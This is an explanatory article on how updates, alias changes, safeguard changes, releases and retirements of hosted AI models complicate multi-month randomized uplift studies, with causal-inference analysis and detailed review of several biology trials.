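# Model version changes during multi-month AI uplift studies

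## What an uplift study is and how its AI can change partway

An uplift study measures how well people perform a task with access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, compared with a stated alternative, usually the internet without AI. The difference, called the uplift, can be zero or negative. Most uplift studies test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which companies run on their own computers and users reach over the internet. AI companies and governments use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. Much of the attention has gone to biology, because an AI that helps a scientist design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen. Companies update, replace and retire their models on their own schedules, so a study that runs for months may end with a different AI from the one it started with.

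### Two arms and an estimate

The usual design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to a treatment arm, which gets the AI under study, or a control arm, which gets the alternative. If participants chose their own arm, the most motivated and skilled might all end up in one, and the comparison would mix the effects of motivation and skill with the effect of the AI. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured.

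*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Some studies allowed the control arm only internet search or tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or different software. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the control arm had.

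At the end the researchers compare results. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 40 of 80 people finish a task with the AI and 30 of 80 finish it without. The effect estimate is 50% minus 37.5%, or 12.5 percentage points. Another 160 people would have given a somewhat different figure, so researchers also report a confidence interval. If they repeated the whole study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. For a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, in arms of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard approximation is

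(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

which here runs from about −3 to +28 points. The data are compatible with a large benefit and also with none. Four times as many participants would halve the width, and the same percentages would then give an interval from about 5 to 20 points.

Some studies report a ratio rather than a difference, so "no effect" is 1 instead of 0. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology questions as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Intervals of either kind account for chance in who took part and which arm they were assigned to, but not for changes to the AI during the study.

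### Why studies of trained biologists take months

Laboratory work is slow because cells need time to grow, and a mistake may not show until two days later. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab (a lab for hands-on work with living material and liquids). The task took about three days. The first two generally ended in an overnight wait, and each stage depended on success in the one before. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

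The preparation takes time too. The task has to be hard enough that few people in the control arm can finish it, because otherwise there is no room for uplift to appear. The Los Alamos team thought that finding an ideal task would require testing candidates on a great many volunteers. A human-subjects review board approved their design before anyone enrolled. They wrote that studies of this kind "can take months to plan and run". This is true of larger trials too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 laboratory sessions over eight weeks, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the whole effort took four people more than a year.

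Those participants were novices. Trained life scientists are fewer and have jobs, which is part of why METR expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder to set up. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had wanted practising lawyers for a study of legal work but settled for law students because lawyers' time cost too much. Researchers who need narrow scientific specialists face a similar trade-off. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) is an observational study, without a control arm, of ten biologists who examine where in a tissue molecular activity takes place. The researchers found them through existing collaborations, earlier interviews and email. A trial that needed a hundred such people would probably have to enrol them in batches over many months, and the last batch could easily use a different AI from the first.

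### The parts of a hosted AI system

A participant who has "used Claude" has used several things at once, and the company can change most of them separately.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights with a dated or numbered identifier (ID). Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given ID stay the same for as long as the ID exists. The promise does not cover the systems that deliver the model to users, which include safety classifiers and the "sampling logic" that picks words from the probabilities the model produces. Updates to these systems occasionally change behaviour in minor ways, and Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly.

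A system prompt is text that an AI company places before the user's first message, giving the model background facts and instructions on how to answer. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises the prompt in its chat applications from time to time. For current models, it publishes only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. A researcher whose participants search the web through the application therefore cannot look up the instructions the model was given.

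Safeguards are the classifiers and rules around a model that block a request or send it to another model. They matter more in biology than in almost any other field. On Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, automated checks examine everything the model reads, including requests, files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a large fraction of questions in areas such as virology, toxicology and drug design trigger these checks, and that a less capable model, Opus 5, may then answer. Anthropic does not currently recommend either Fable model for professional biology research. If a trial assigned biologists to Fable 5.1 through the chat application, much of what it measured could be the effect of Opus 5.

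The AI's tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, can also change. Claude Science, the product that the ten spatial biologists used, includes a second AI that checks the analysis and flags possible errors. Replacing that reviewer could change how many mistakes a biologist catches, even if the main model stayed the same. Some systems also have a router, which chooses the model that handles each message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a single system that switches automatically between models, so two people using it may have reached different models.

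People use an AI model through either a chat application or an application programming interface (API). A chat application is a website or phone app where the company writes the system prompt and sets most of the defaults. These include how long the model reasons before it answers, which OpenAI adjusts periodically in ChatGPT. An API lets a researcher's own software send requests to the model, and the researcher can write the system prompt, name the model and fix many of the settings. Researchers who want to know how people fare with the product they would actually use have a reason to prefer the application, but it gives them much less control.

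The model name a researcher sends through an API may be the ID of a specific snapshot or an alias, which the company can point to a different snapshot without the researcher changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes the alias `chat-latest` as pointing to the latest model in ChatGPT, with regular changes to the underlying snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Researchers can't reliably tell an alias from a snapshot ID by its format. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is the ID of a fixed snapshot, since Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with that generation.

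### Six kinds of change

The examples here are invented. They concern a six-month trial of a fictional model called Helix.

1. A silent update is a change to the hosted system that the company does not tell users about when it happens. *In week 9 the company rewrites Helix's system prompt, and the answers become shorter.*
2. An alias can move to a new snapshot. *The trial's software requests "helix-latest" every day; until 30 April that means the January snapshot, and from 1 May the April one.*
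3. The company can change the safeguards. *A stricter classifier goes live in week 12, and a weaker model now answers most questions about viruses.*
4. A serving fault is an error in the software or machines that run the model, which makes answers worse without anyone intending it. *For six days a misconfigured server garbles one long answer in ten.*
5. A new release puts another model within reach, and participants may adopt it. *Helix 2 appears in the menu in month three, and 30 of the 50 people in the treatment arm switch within a week.*
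6. A retirement withdraws a model altogether. *Helix disappears in month five, before the last 20 participants have begun.*

The categories overlap. For example, a company that tightens a classifier without announcing it has both changed the safeguards and made a silent update. Separating the categories is still useful because researchers can detect some changes far more easily than others, and can detect more of them through an API than through a chat application.

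| Change | Through a chat application | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | No, except as altered answers | No, if the weights and ID stay the same |
| Alias moved to a new snapshot | Only if the company publishes a notice | Yes, if the researcher records the version behind each response |
| Change of safeguards | In part: some switches produce a notice | In part: a block can produce a code |
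| Serving fault | Only as odd answers | As error messages or odd answers |
| New release | Yes, usually in the menu | Yes, as a new ID; a study that names a snapshot keeps it |
| Retirement | Yes, when the model leaves the menu | Yes, usually with advance notice |

Aliases are easier to track through the API. An older edition of OpenAI's *Models* explains that the response to a request names the specific version that produced it, so software can store that name with every answer. Anthropic's *Release notes* and OpenAI's changelog also help, since they list dated changes to the API, newest first. A chat user sees a product name instead, and a log of API changes may not apply to the chat application.

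Changes to safeguards are harder to track. When a check on Fable 5.1 sends a question to another model, the chat application shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Through the API, a blocked request returns a "stop reason" unless the customer has set up automatic switching. A researcher can use these signals to see that a check intervened on a request, but not to date a revision of the classifier. If there are more blocks in June than in May, the check may have become stricter, or participants may have moved on to more sensitive questions. Some safeguards may give no signal. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in which Anthropic described limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models, in a way that users would not see. Anthropic now lists that category among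 the visible switches. Although the category did not concern biology, the case shows that a company can selectively weaken answers without notifying users.

A model's retirement is the easiest change to anticipate, at least for studies that use the API. OpenAI commits in *Deprecations* to at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. It emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Even six months' notice would not cover a year-long study, and the API dates do not apply to the chat application, from which OpenAI has removed models while keeping them in the API.

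### Three kinds of validity

How a change to the AI affects a study's conclusions depends on the conclusion, and methodologists distinguish three kinds of validity. Internal validity is the extent to which access to the AI alone explains the difference between the arms. External validity is the extent to which the effect holds for other people, settings and outcomes. Construct validity is the extent to which what researchers delivered and measured matches what they say they studied.

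If everyone in the treatment arm of a Helix trial switches to Helix 2 halfway through, the comparison between arms may still be fair, but the result is not the effect of Helix alone. If only some of them switch, Paskov and colleagues would also count that against the trial's internal validity, because the treatment is no longer the same for everyone in the arm. A trial that keeps Helix unchanged throughout can avoid both problems, but its results may still reveal little about the model biologists are using by the time the trial is published.

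## What a trial estimates when the treatment changes: theory and practitioners' reports

The effect of a treatment on one person is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. Suppose a trial measures how many hours a biologist needs for a task. Let Y(1) be the hours with access to Helix, the fictional model introduced above, and Y(0) the hours the same biologist would need without it. Helix then saves that biologist Y(0) − Y(1) hours. Nobody can observe both numbers, so a trial estimates the average saving over all its participants:

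E[Y(0)] − E[Y(1)]

where E stands for the average. Random assignment makes this possible, because the control arm's hours then show roughly what the treatment arm would have needed without Helix.

### The one-version assumption

This notation relies on two unstated assumptions, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) spells out. The first is that a participant's result does not depend on who else got the treatment. This fails if a biologist with Helix passes on its advice to a colleague in the control arm. The second is that the treatment has only one version, or at least that any differences between versions do not affect the outcome. In 1980 the statistician Donald Rubin combined the two into the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.

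Model updates can violate the one-version assumption. For example, a task might take a biologist 40 hours without AI, 36 with Helix's January snapshot and 28 with the April one. Y(1) then has two values, and "the effect of Helix on this biologist" could mean a saving of 4 hours or 12.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss the same problem in surgery, where patients of different surgeons receive the same treatment on paper. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a in version k. Under the one-version assumption, a person's Y(1, k) is the same for every k. A change to the treatment violates this assumption only if it affects the outcome being measured, so the same change can matter for one outcome and not for another. If the company rewrites Helix's system prompt and the answers become shorter, biologists may finish sooner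 without becoming any more accurate. The treatment would then have two versions in a trial of speed but still only one in a trial of accuracy.

How big a change must be before it counts as a new intervention is partly a matter of judgment. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, report a four-week trial of an AI tutor in English secondary schools. They call such a tutor a "moving intervention", but deny that every software update creates a new intervention. They argue that the underlying model and the interface may change quickly, while functions such as diagnostic feedback last longer and the teaching aim lasts longer still. That seems right for a tutor, but functions may be less durable in biology, where a stricter safeguard can remove one, such as answering questions about viruses, without any change to the model.

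Researchers can treat each version as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan note that this requires a record of who received which version and leaves fewer people for each comparison. The separate estimates may also not be the ones a decision-maker needs. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon wants to know the average outcome across surgeons. A laboratory director deciding whether to pay for Helix similarly needs an average across versions, since the company will choose the version. But a regulator deciding whether the company may release Helix 2 needs an estimate for that model.

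### The pooled effect as a weighted average

Suppose a trial runs for 26 weeks. Everyone in the treatment arm uses version A of Helix for the first 10 weeks and version B for the remaining 16. Version A saves 10% of the time a task takes without AI, and version B saves 30%. Both arms complete the same number of similar tasks every week, and the control arm gets neither faster nor slower. An analyst who pools all 26 weeks will find a saving of

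(10 × 10% + 16 × 30%) / 26 = 22.3%

Helix saved 10% with version A and 30% with version B, so the trial's estimate of 22.3% does not describe its saving in any week. Recruiting more biologists would not fix this, because the confidence interval would narrow around 22.3% until it excluded both 10% and 30%.

The general result takes three steps. Let pₖ be the share of the treatment arm's outcomes that fall in the period when version k was in service. The average outcome in the treatment arm is the sum, over versions, of pₖ times the arm's average in that period. If the researchers enrol both arms at the same relative rate throughout, the control arm's outcomes fall into the same periods in the same shares, so its average breaks up in the same way. Subtracting one from the other gives

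pooled effect = Σ pₖ × Δₖ

where Δₖ is the difference between the arms while version k was in service. Hours and percentages average alike in the example because the control arm's times stay constant. (A team that averaged the logarithms of completion times would get 22.9%.)

The weights depend on how much data the researchers collected under each version, regardless of how much anyone cares about that version. The estimate would have been 14.6% if version B had arrived after week 20, and 26.9% if it had arrived after week 4. The estimate also depends on enrolment. If version B arrived after week 10 as before, but biologists had completed three quarters of the tasks by then, the estimate would be 15%. Two teams could therefore follow the same protocol, start two months apart and publish quite different figures without either making a mistake.

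VanderWeele and Hernan prove a more general theorem that allows people in the same arm to receive different versions. In a randomised trial, the ordinary difference between the arms equals the effect of giving everyone the treatment, in the version each person would have received, compared with giving everyone the control condition. This holds even if the researchers do not know who got which version. VanderWeele and Hernan call a treatment in a particular version a "regime", and a treatment together with the rule for assigning versions a "policy". A trial that runs through an update estimates the effect of a policy, which is access to whatever the company served during those 26 weeks. They add that a statement such as "treatment is better than control" always refers to the current policies for assigning versions. An AI company can change its policy the day after the trial ends, whereas the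 policies for assigning surgeons may hold for years.

### Changes that reach everyone and changes that do not

If version B replaces version A for the whole treatment arm on the same day, the comparison between the arms is still valid because random assignment did not depend on the release date. Both arms run over the same weeks, so a holiday or new laboratory equipment affects them equally, and access to Helix remains the only systematic difference. As Paskov and colleagues put it, the trial then estimates the effect of exposure to a changing system over a specified period.

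The comparison between versions lacks this protection because nobody randomised the release date. By week 11 the participants had practised with Helix for ten weeks, which could explain some of the jump from 10% to 30%. The control arm cannot correct for this, since its members were not practising with Helix. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on experiments with interactive language models, also notes that results for a new model may depend on what users learned from earlier ones. For example, a biologist who found in week 3 that version A was bad at statistics may never discover that version B is good at it.

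Researchers sometimes discard the first weeks of data as a "burn-in" period so that early novelty does not distort the result. With language models, dropping those weeks changes how much weight the later stages of adaptation receive. *When Both Sides Adapt* therefore advises specifying the estimand (the exact quantity the experiment should estimate) before deciding whether to drop any data. VanderWeele and Hernan's theorem assumes a treatment given at a single point in time. When treatment continues, the version a person gets early on can influence whether that person keeps using the treatment, and an analysis of later use then needs data on versions. In a six-month trial, the theorem therefore covers the original assignment to access but not the effect of using Helix in any particular week.

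Exposure can also be uneven within the treatment arm. Suppose version B is added to the menu alongside version A. Half the participants are adept with AI and would save 15% with version A or 35% with version B. The other half would save 5% or 25%. Version B therefore adds 20 percentage points for everyone. If only the adept half switch, they save 35% and the others save 5%, so a naive comparison of the two groups puts version B's benefit at 30 points. Comparing the whole treatment arm with the control arm gives an average saving of 20%, which is the correct average effect of offering these people Helix and letting them choose a version.

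Paskov and colleagues say that such uneven exposure weakens a trial's internal validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines, lists model updates during a study among the threats to internal validity without separating uniform from uneven ones. Both seem too strict about the comparison between arms, which keeps a causal meaning under VanderWeele and Hernan's theorem however unevenly the versions spread. But their objection fully applies to any claim about a particular version.

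Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* that versions can affect the outcome without biasing the comparison, so long as they are unrelated to who receives the treatment. They also warn that even a large randomised trial can fail to estimate the intended effect if it lacks adequate experimental control and blinding (keeping people unaware of which arm they are in). This warning is quite relevant to uplift studies, because people who are chatting with an AI usually know it.

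Knaeble and colleagues measure the error with K, the trial's estimate minus the effect it was meant to estimate. In the 26-week example, K is 12.3 points if the target is version A's effect and −7.7 points if it is version B's. We can calculate these values only because the example stipulates the true effects. A real team would have to use its knowledge of the subject to propose a plausible range for K, then check whether its conclusion holds across that range.

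Without random assignment, even the estimate of the average effect over versions can be biased. VanderWeele and Hernan describe a hypothetical population split evenly between two health plans. Members of one plan are more likely to have surgery, and more likely to get the weaker surgeon if they do. The true average effect of surgery is a gain of 28.6 percentage points, but a simple comparison of people with and without surgery gives 27.1. The gap is small because of the numbers they chose. An AI equivalent would be an employer that urges all its staff to use AI and buys them the cheapest model available.

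A change in recruitment can distort the estimate more. Suppose that control tasks take 40 hours before the update and 30 after it, because the laboratory has bought better equipment. Treatment tasks take 36 hours with version A and 21 with version B, so the savings are again 10% and 30%. If three quarters of the control tasks fall before the update and three quarters of the treatment tasks fall after it, the averages are 37.5 and 24.75 hours. The apparent saving is 34%, more than either version produces. The weighted-average formula no longer applies, because the two arms have different shares of each period. Regression models that include calendar time can correct for this if both arms have enough data in each period.

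Uneven exposure to model versions is sometimes useful. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in stages because they cannot serve everyone at once. If who waits depends on server capacity or geography, and is unrelated to people's skill or motivation, comparing early and late recipients can come close to a randomised comparison of versions.

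### When the control arm also uses AI

In the examples so far, the control arm worked without AI. But many biologists now use AI every day, and if a trial lets them continue, its control condition changes over time too. The next example is a trial that compares a specialised biology assistant with whatever AI the participants already use. The numbers are percentage points of time saved relative to working without AI.

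| | At the start | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment arm | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Control arm | 5 | 25 | +20 |
| Measured uplift | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The trial finds an uplift of 5 points at the start and 5 at the end, although the total assistance biologists were getting from AI rose by 20 points in both arms. No amount of data from these two arms would reveal the rise, because both use AI and the trial has no arm without it. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI had become no more useful to biologists.

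Whether this is a defect depends on what the estimate is used for. A laboratory that already pays for a general chatbot and is deciding whether to buy the specialised assistant too should look at the 5-point figure. A government that wants to compare what biologists can do now with what they could do before AI needs the other figure, and a flat line would badly mislead it.

For example, control pupils in Harrison and colleagues' tutoring trial revised with any resources they liked except the AI tutor, and some used other digital platforms. Pupils assigned to the tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48). Harrison and colleagues interpret this as value added to ordinary revision, which in some classes already involved a lot of technology. They cannot say how many classes this was true of, because teachers returned a survey about it for only 6 of the 39 class-level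 trials.

A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described the same difficulty in studies of programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so those working without Copilot still had some help. Another practitioner compared the gradual shift in reference points to a boiling frog, because each step is too small to notice and comparisons between successive studies can hide a large change in what people can do.

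Forbidding AI in the control arm keeps the baseline constant only if participants comply. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where control patients usually cannot get the drug. If a fifth of the control arm secretly used a model that saves 30%, that arm's average saving would be 6 points, and the measured uplift would be 24 points instead of 30. As the forbidden model improves, each participant who cheats reduces the measured uplift by more.

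### What practitioners have seen

Paskov and colleagues' 16 interviews are the main evidence on how people who run these studies encounter the problem. The researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025 and published their findings in March 2026. They first interviewed lead authors on published uplift studies and staff at AI companies that had reported such studies, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Each interview lasted 30 to 70 minutes and covered the design of a recent study, the difficulties that arose and possible solutions. Two people coded each transcript independently. Biology was the most common subject, with 6 of the 16 studies discussed.

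One theme was intervention fidelity, meaning whether participants receive the treatment the study design specified. The practitioners reported that companies often change models, system prompts, safety filters or tools without disclosing it, and that these changes can materially affect results. Many practitioners could not tell which version they were using.

The most detailed account in the paper came from Expert N, a practitioner working on a cybersecurity study. When the team began designing the experiment, publicly available models could run code and install Python tools. Later, the team got many more refusals "from the same exact model" and could no longer access the earlier snapshot. Expert N said that someone who unknowingly ran a three-month study through such a change would be "comparing apples and oranges".

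Expert N inferred from the model's behaviour that an update had caused the refusals, but a stricter classifier in front of unchanged weights could have produced the same refusals. Both would hinder participants equally. The difference matters to researchers because access to a fixed snapshot would restore the old weights but might leave the stricter classifier in place.

The sample limits how far these accounts generalise. The researchers contacted 53 people and interviewed 16. Fourteen of the 16 worked for institutions in the United States, and ten had worked on only one uplift study. Only one was at an AI company, although company staff are most likely to know when a hosted model changed and why. Paskov and colleagues describe poor visibility of model versions as common among the interviewees but do not count how many raised it. The later interviews produced few new themes, so the list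 of difficulties may be fairly complete for this small circle of researchers. The interviews are good evidence that model changes during a study are a practical problem, but they cannot establish how often such changes happen or how much they move an estimate, and nobody in the paper reports a measured effect.

Several interviewees doubted that repeating a study would isolate the effect of a new model version. One said that the same people, tested again six months later, would perform differently just because they were more familiar with language models. Another complained about reviewers who ask for results on a different model, because rerunning a trial, unlike rerunning a benchmark, requires recruiting a new group of participants.

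## Trials that ran through a model release

A few published trials ran through a model change and give its date. The most relevant to biology is the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 with 12 of the 39 sessions remaining.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

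No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods, and 81% were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions. They chose their own methods and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

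The team blocked the control arm's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the laptops it supplied and on the network. Four of the 76 control participants said in exit surveys that they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. AI improvements over that summer therefore had little chance to affect the control arm. The treatment arm's models ran without safety classifiers, so a stricter classifier could not have weakened the treatment during the trial.

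Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so the data are compatible with both a modest benefit and a modest harm. Hong and colleagues had chosen their sample size expecting 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without it.

The AI arm did somewhat better on the single tasks. The risk ratio in this table is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

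| Task | When participants could start | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | Session 1 | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | Early, after passing the warm-up or trying it for ten days | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | Early, on the same condition | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | After success in cell culture | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
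| RNA quantification | Session 23 | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, which they had not planned in advance. The model treats the five effects as related, so results from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. It estimates that novices with AI are 1.42 times as likely as those without it to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. People with AI also tended to get further into each task, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

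These results are about novices. As of May 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial that measured AI uplift for trained biologists. Experts have taken part in uplift studies, but only by writing plans or answering questions at a computer. Hong and colleagues point out that people with domain knowledge can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which novices often cannot. A new model might therefore matter much more or much less to an expert than to an undergraduate, and we can't tell which from this trial.

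### New models in August

At the start, the AI arm could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models. Participants could switch between them or consult several at once. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, which Hong and colleagues call day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, day 35. These day numbers must count sessions, since 7 August was the 43rd calendar day of the trial. Participants therefore had access to GPT-5 for 12 sessions (48 of the 156 laboratory hours) and to Opus 4.1 for 5 (20 hours).

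The trial was carefully documented, but its dates are still hard to work out. A figure caption in the same paper puts the arrival of GPT-5 in week 5, but 7 August fell in week 7. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 to the public on 5 August, so participants seem to have waited almost two weeks for it. Using public release dates to reconstruct which models participants had would therefore give a badly wrong count of Opus 4.1 sessions.

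The number of models released during the trial is also uncertain. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in a post for METR that four new frontier models launched while the trial ran, but the paper lists two additions. The two figures probably count different things. The paper lists models that participants could use, and the trial blocked models from every company except Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Righetti does not name the four, but an industry-wide count would include models that participants could not use, such as xAI's Grok 4, launched in July 2025. The paper's figure is the relevant one for describing the treatment, while Righetti's is more relevant for judging how quickly the result fell behind the frontier.

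The release of GPT-5 did not breach the protocol, because Hong and colleagues had defined the treatment by company, not by version. Their definition covers the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families and gives models such as o3 only as examples. In VanderWeele and Hernan's terms, the trial estimates the effect of a policy of giving access to whatever these three companies offered that summer, and random assignment protects that estimate. The statistical plan also covers "intercurrent events", meaning events after randomisation that affect what an outcome means. It lists dropping out, withdrawal and departures from the protocol, and keeps everyone in the arm they started in. It does not list model releases, although they would fit the definition.

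Over the whole trial, OpenAI's models produced 42% of the AI arm's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Gemini 33% and Claude 26%. These totals are by company, so they don't show how quickly people took up GPT-5. The list of models has two additions and no withdrawals, and Hong and colleagues do not discuss whether o3 and the other early models stayed available after 7 August. If some of them disappeared, people who had learned to work with them would have had to switch. The subgroup analyses cover reasoning ability, earlier experience with biology and with language models, and how heavily people used AI or YouTube, but none splits the results by release date.

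Such a split would have provided little information about the primary outcome. At the control arm's success rate, about five of the 77 people with AI would complete the core tasks. If half of those successes came in the last 12 sessions, and GPT-5 doubled the number in that period, two or three more people would have finished, raising the arm's success rate by about 3 points. The trial's confidence interval is almost 17 points wide, so GPT-5 could have been much better than its predecessors without a visible effect on the primary outcome.

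### Model, practice and timing

The results for single tasks contain more successes. The two highest risk ratios in the table are for virus production and RNA quantification, the tasks that people reached last. RNA quantification opened at session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions. By contrast, half of the AI arm had passed micropipetting about two days after starting it. This timing can make it seem plausible that GPT-5 caused the rise in risk ratios from 1.05 to 1.58.

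The evidence does not support it. All five intervals include 1, and those for the late tasks are so wide that the apparent rise could easily be chance. Even a real rise could have other explanations. By session 23, the AI arm had 22 sessions of practice at getting useful answers from a chatbot, and the control arm had none. Language models of any version may also be more helpful for RNA quantification than for the other tasks. Participants chose which of the available tasks to work on, so the people who attempted RNA quantification may have differed between the arms. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say they cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI on a single task from task difficulty, participants' choices, prerequisites and timing.

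Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so an early effect of AI could carry over into this later result. The percentages in the table correspond to 53 people with AI and 42 without who passed cell culture, of whom 14 and 9 produced the virus. The success rates among those eligible were therefore 26% and 21%, a ratio of 1.23 instead of the 1.54 among all participants. This is no longer a randomised comparison, because AI may have helped weaker participants become eligible. Still, it suggests that a good part of the apparent benefit in virus production came from the earlier benefit in cell culture.

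That earlier benefit, the trial's clearest sign of uplift, came mainly from the models that were on the list in June rather than the August releases. Half of the AI arm had passed cell culture within about 31 days, by the end of July at the latest, while the control arm needed about 45 days to reach the same point. Most of the AI arm's 53 successes therefore came before anyone in the trial could use GPT-5. The difference in speed is statistically significant, as is the difference in success rates among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%).

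Comparing the two arms from 7 August onwards would not isolate the effect of GPT-5 either. By then many people had already passed cell culture, more of them in the AI arm. Those still trying in the AI arm had struggled even with AI, so they might well be weaker than those still trying in the other arm. Random assignment made the arms alike at session 1, but it can't do so for the people left at session 28. The weighted average from the previous section also doesn't apply neatly, because someone who succeeded in mid-August could have grown the cells with advice from o3 and completed the final step with advice from GPT-5.

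Between week 2 and week 8, people in the AI arm came to think AI was helping them less, even though two newer models had become available. People in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. These shifts are decent evidence that adding a new model does not automatically make people feel better served, but poor evidence about GPT-5, because the tasks had also become harder by week 8 and the novelty had worn off.

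The team could have measured what GPT-5 added by randomly giving it to half of the AI arm on 7 August and keeping the other half on the older models. Righetti writes for METR that most of the trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. But each half would have had fewer than 40 people, too few to detect anything except a very large difference. A later reanalysis takes participants' questions from the trial's transcripts and puts them to newer models. This needs no more participants, but it doesn't measure what people do with the newer models' answers.

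### Short tasks at a computer

A new model also came out while Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, were collecting data. They gave 57 novices biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically completed one long coding or design task each. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). In percentages, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

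Participants in the AI condition could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection, and the researchers added it to the list because people outside a study would have had it too. Only 11% of participants (six of 57) used it, and Zhang and colleagues report that it had no significant impact on the results. So few people could hardly have shifted the overall estimate. The finding is weak evidence about Opus 4 itself, because a comparison based on six people who chose the model themselves could miss a large effect.

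The study's design protected it against the release of Opus 4 better than the small numbers might suggest. The ten long-term participants alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next, so each person's results in the two conditions came from roughly the same weeks. They also picked their next question from whichever question set had the fewest completed tasks, partly to keep a change during the study from falling mostly on one set. If the group had instead finished all the virology questions in the first month and all the molecular biology questions in the second, any benefit from Opus 4 would have looked like a difference between the two subjects.

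Short tasks also help. Most questions had a 90-minute limit, so the available models rarely changed while someone was answering. People who did well in the first month still had new questions to answer in the second, which largely avoids the problem of who is left that spoils a before-and-after comparison in the laboratory trial. The study platform also logged every query except those to Gemini's Deep Research feature, so the researchers could tell who had asked which model what. However, alternating can blur the two conditions, since something a participant learned from an AI on one question may help with a later question where AI is forbidden.

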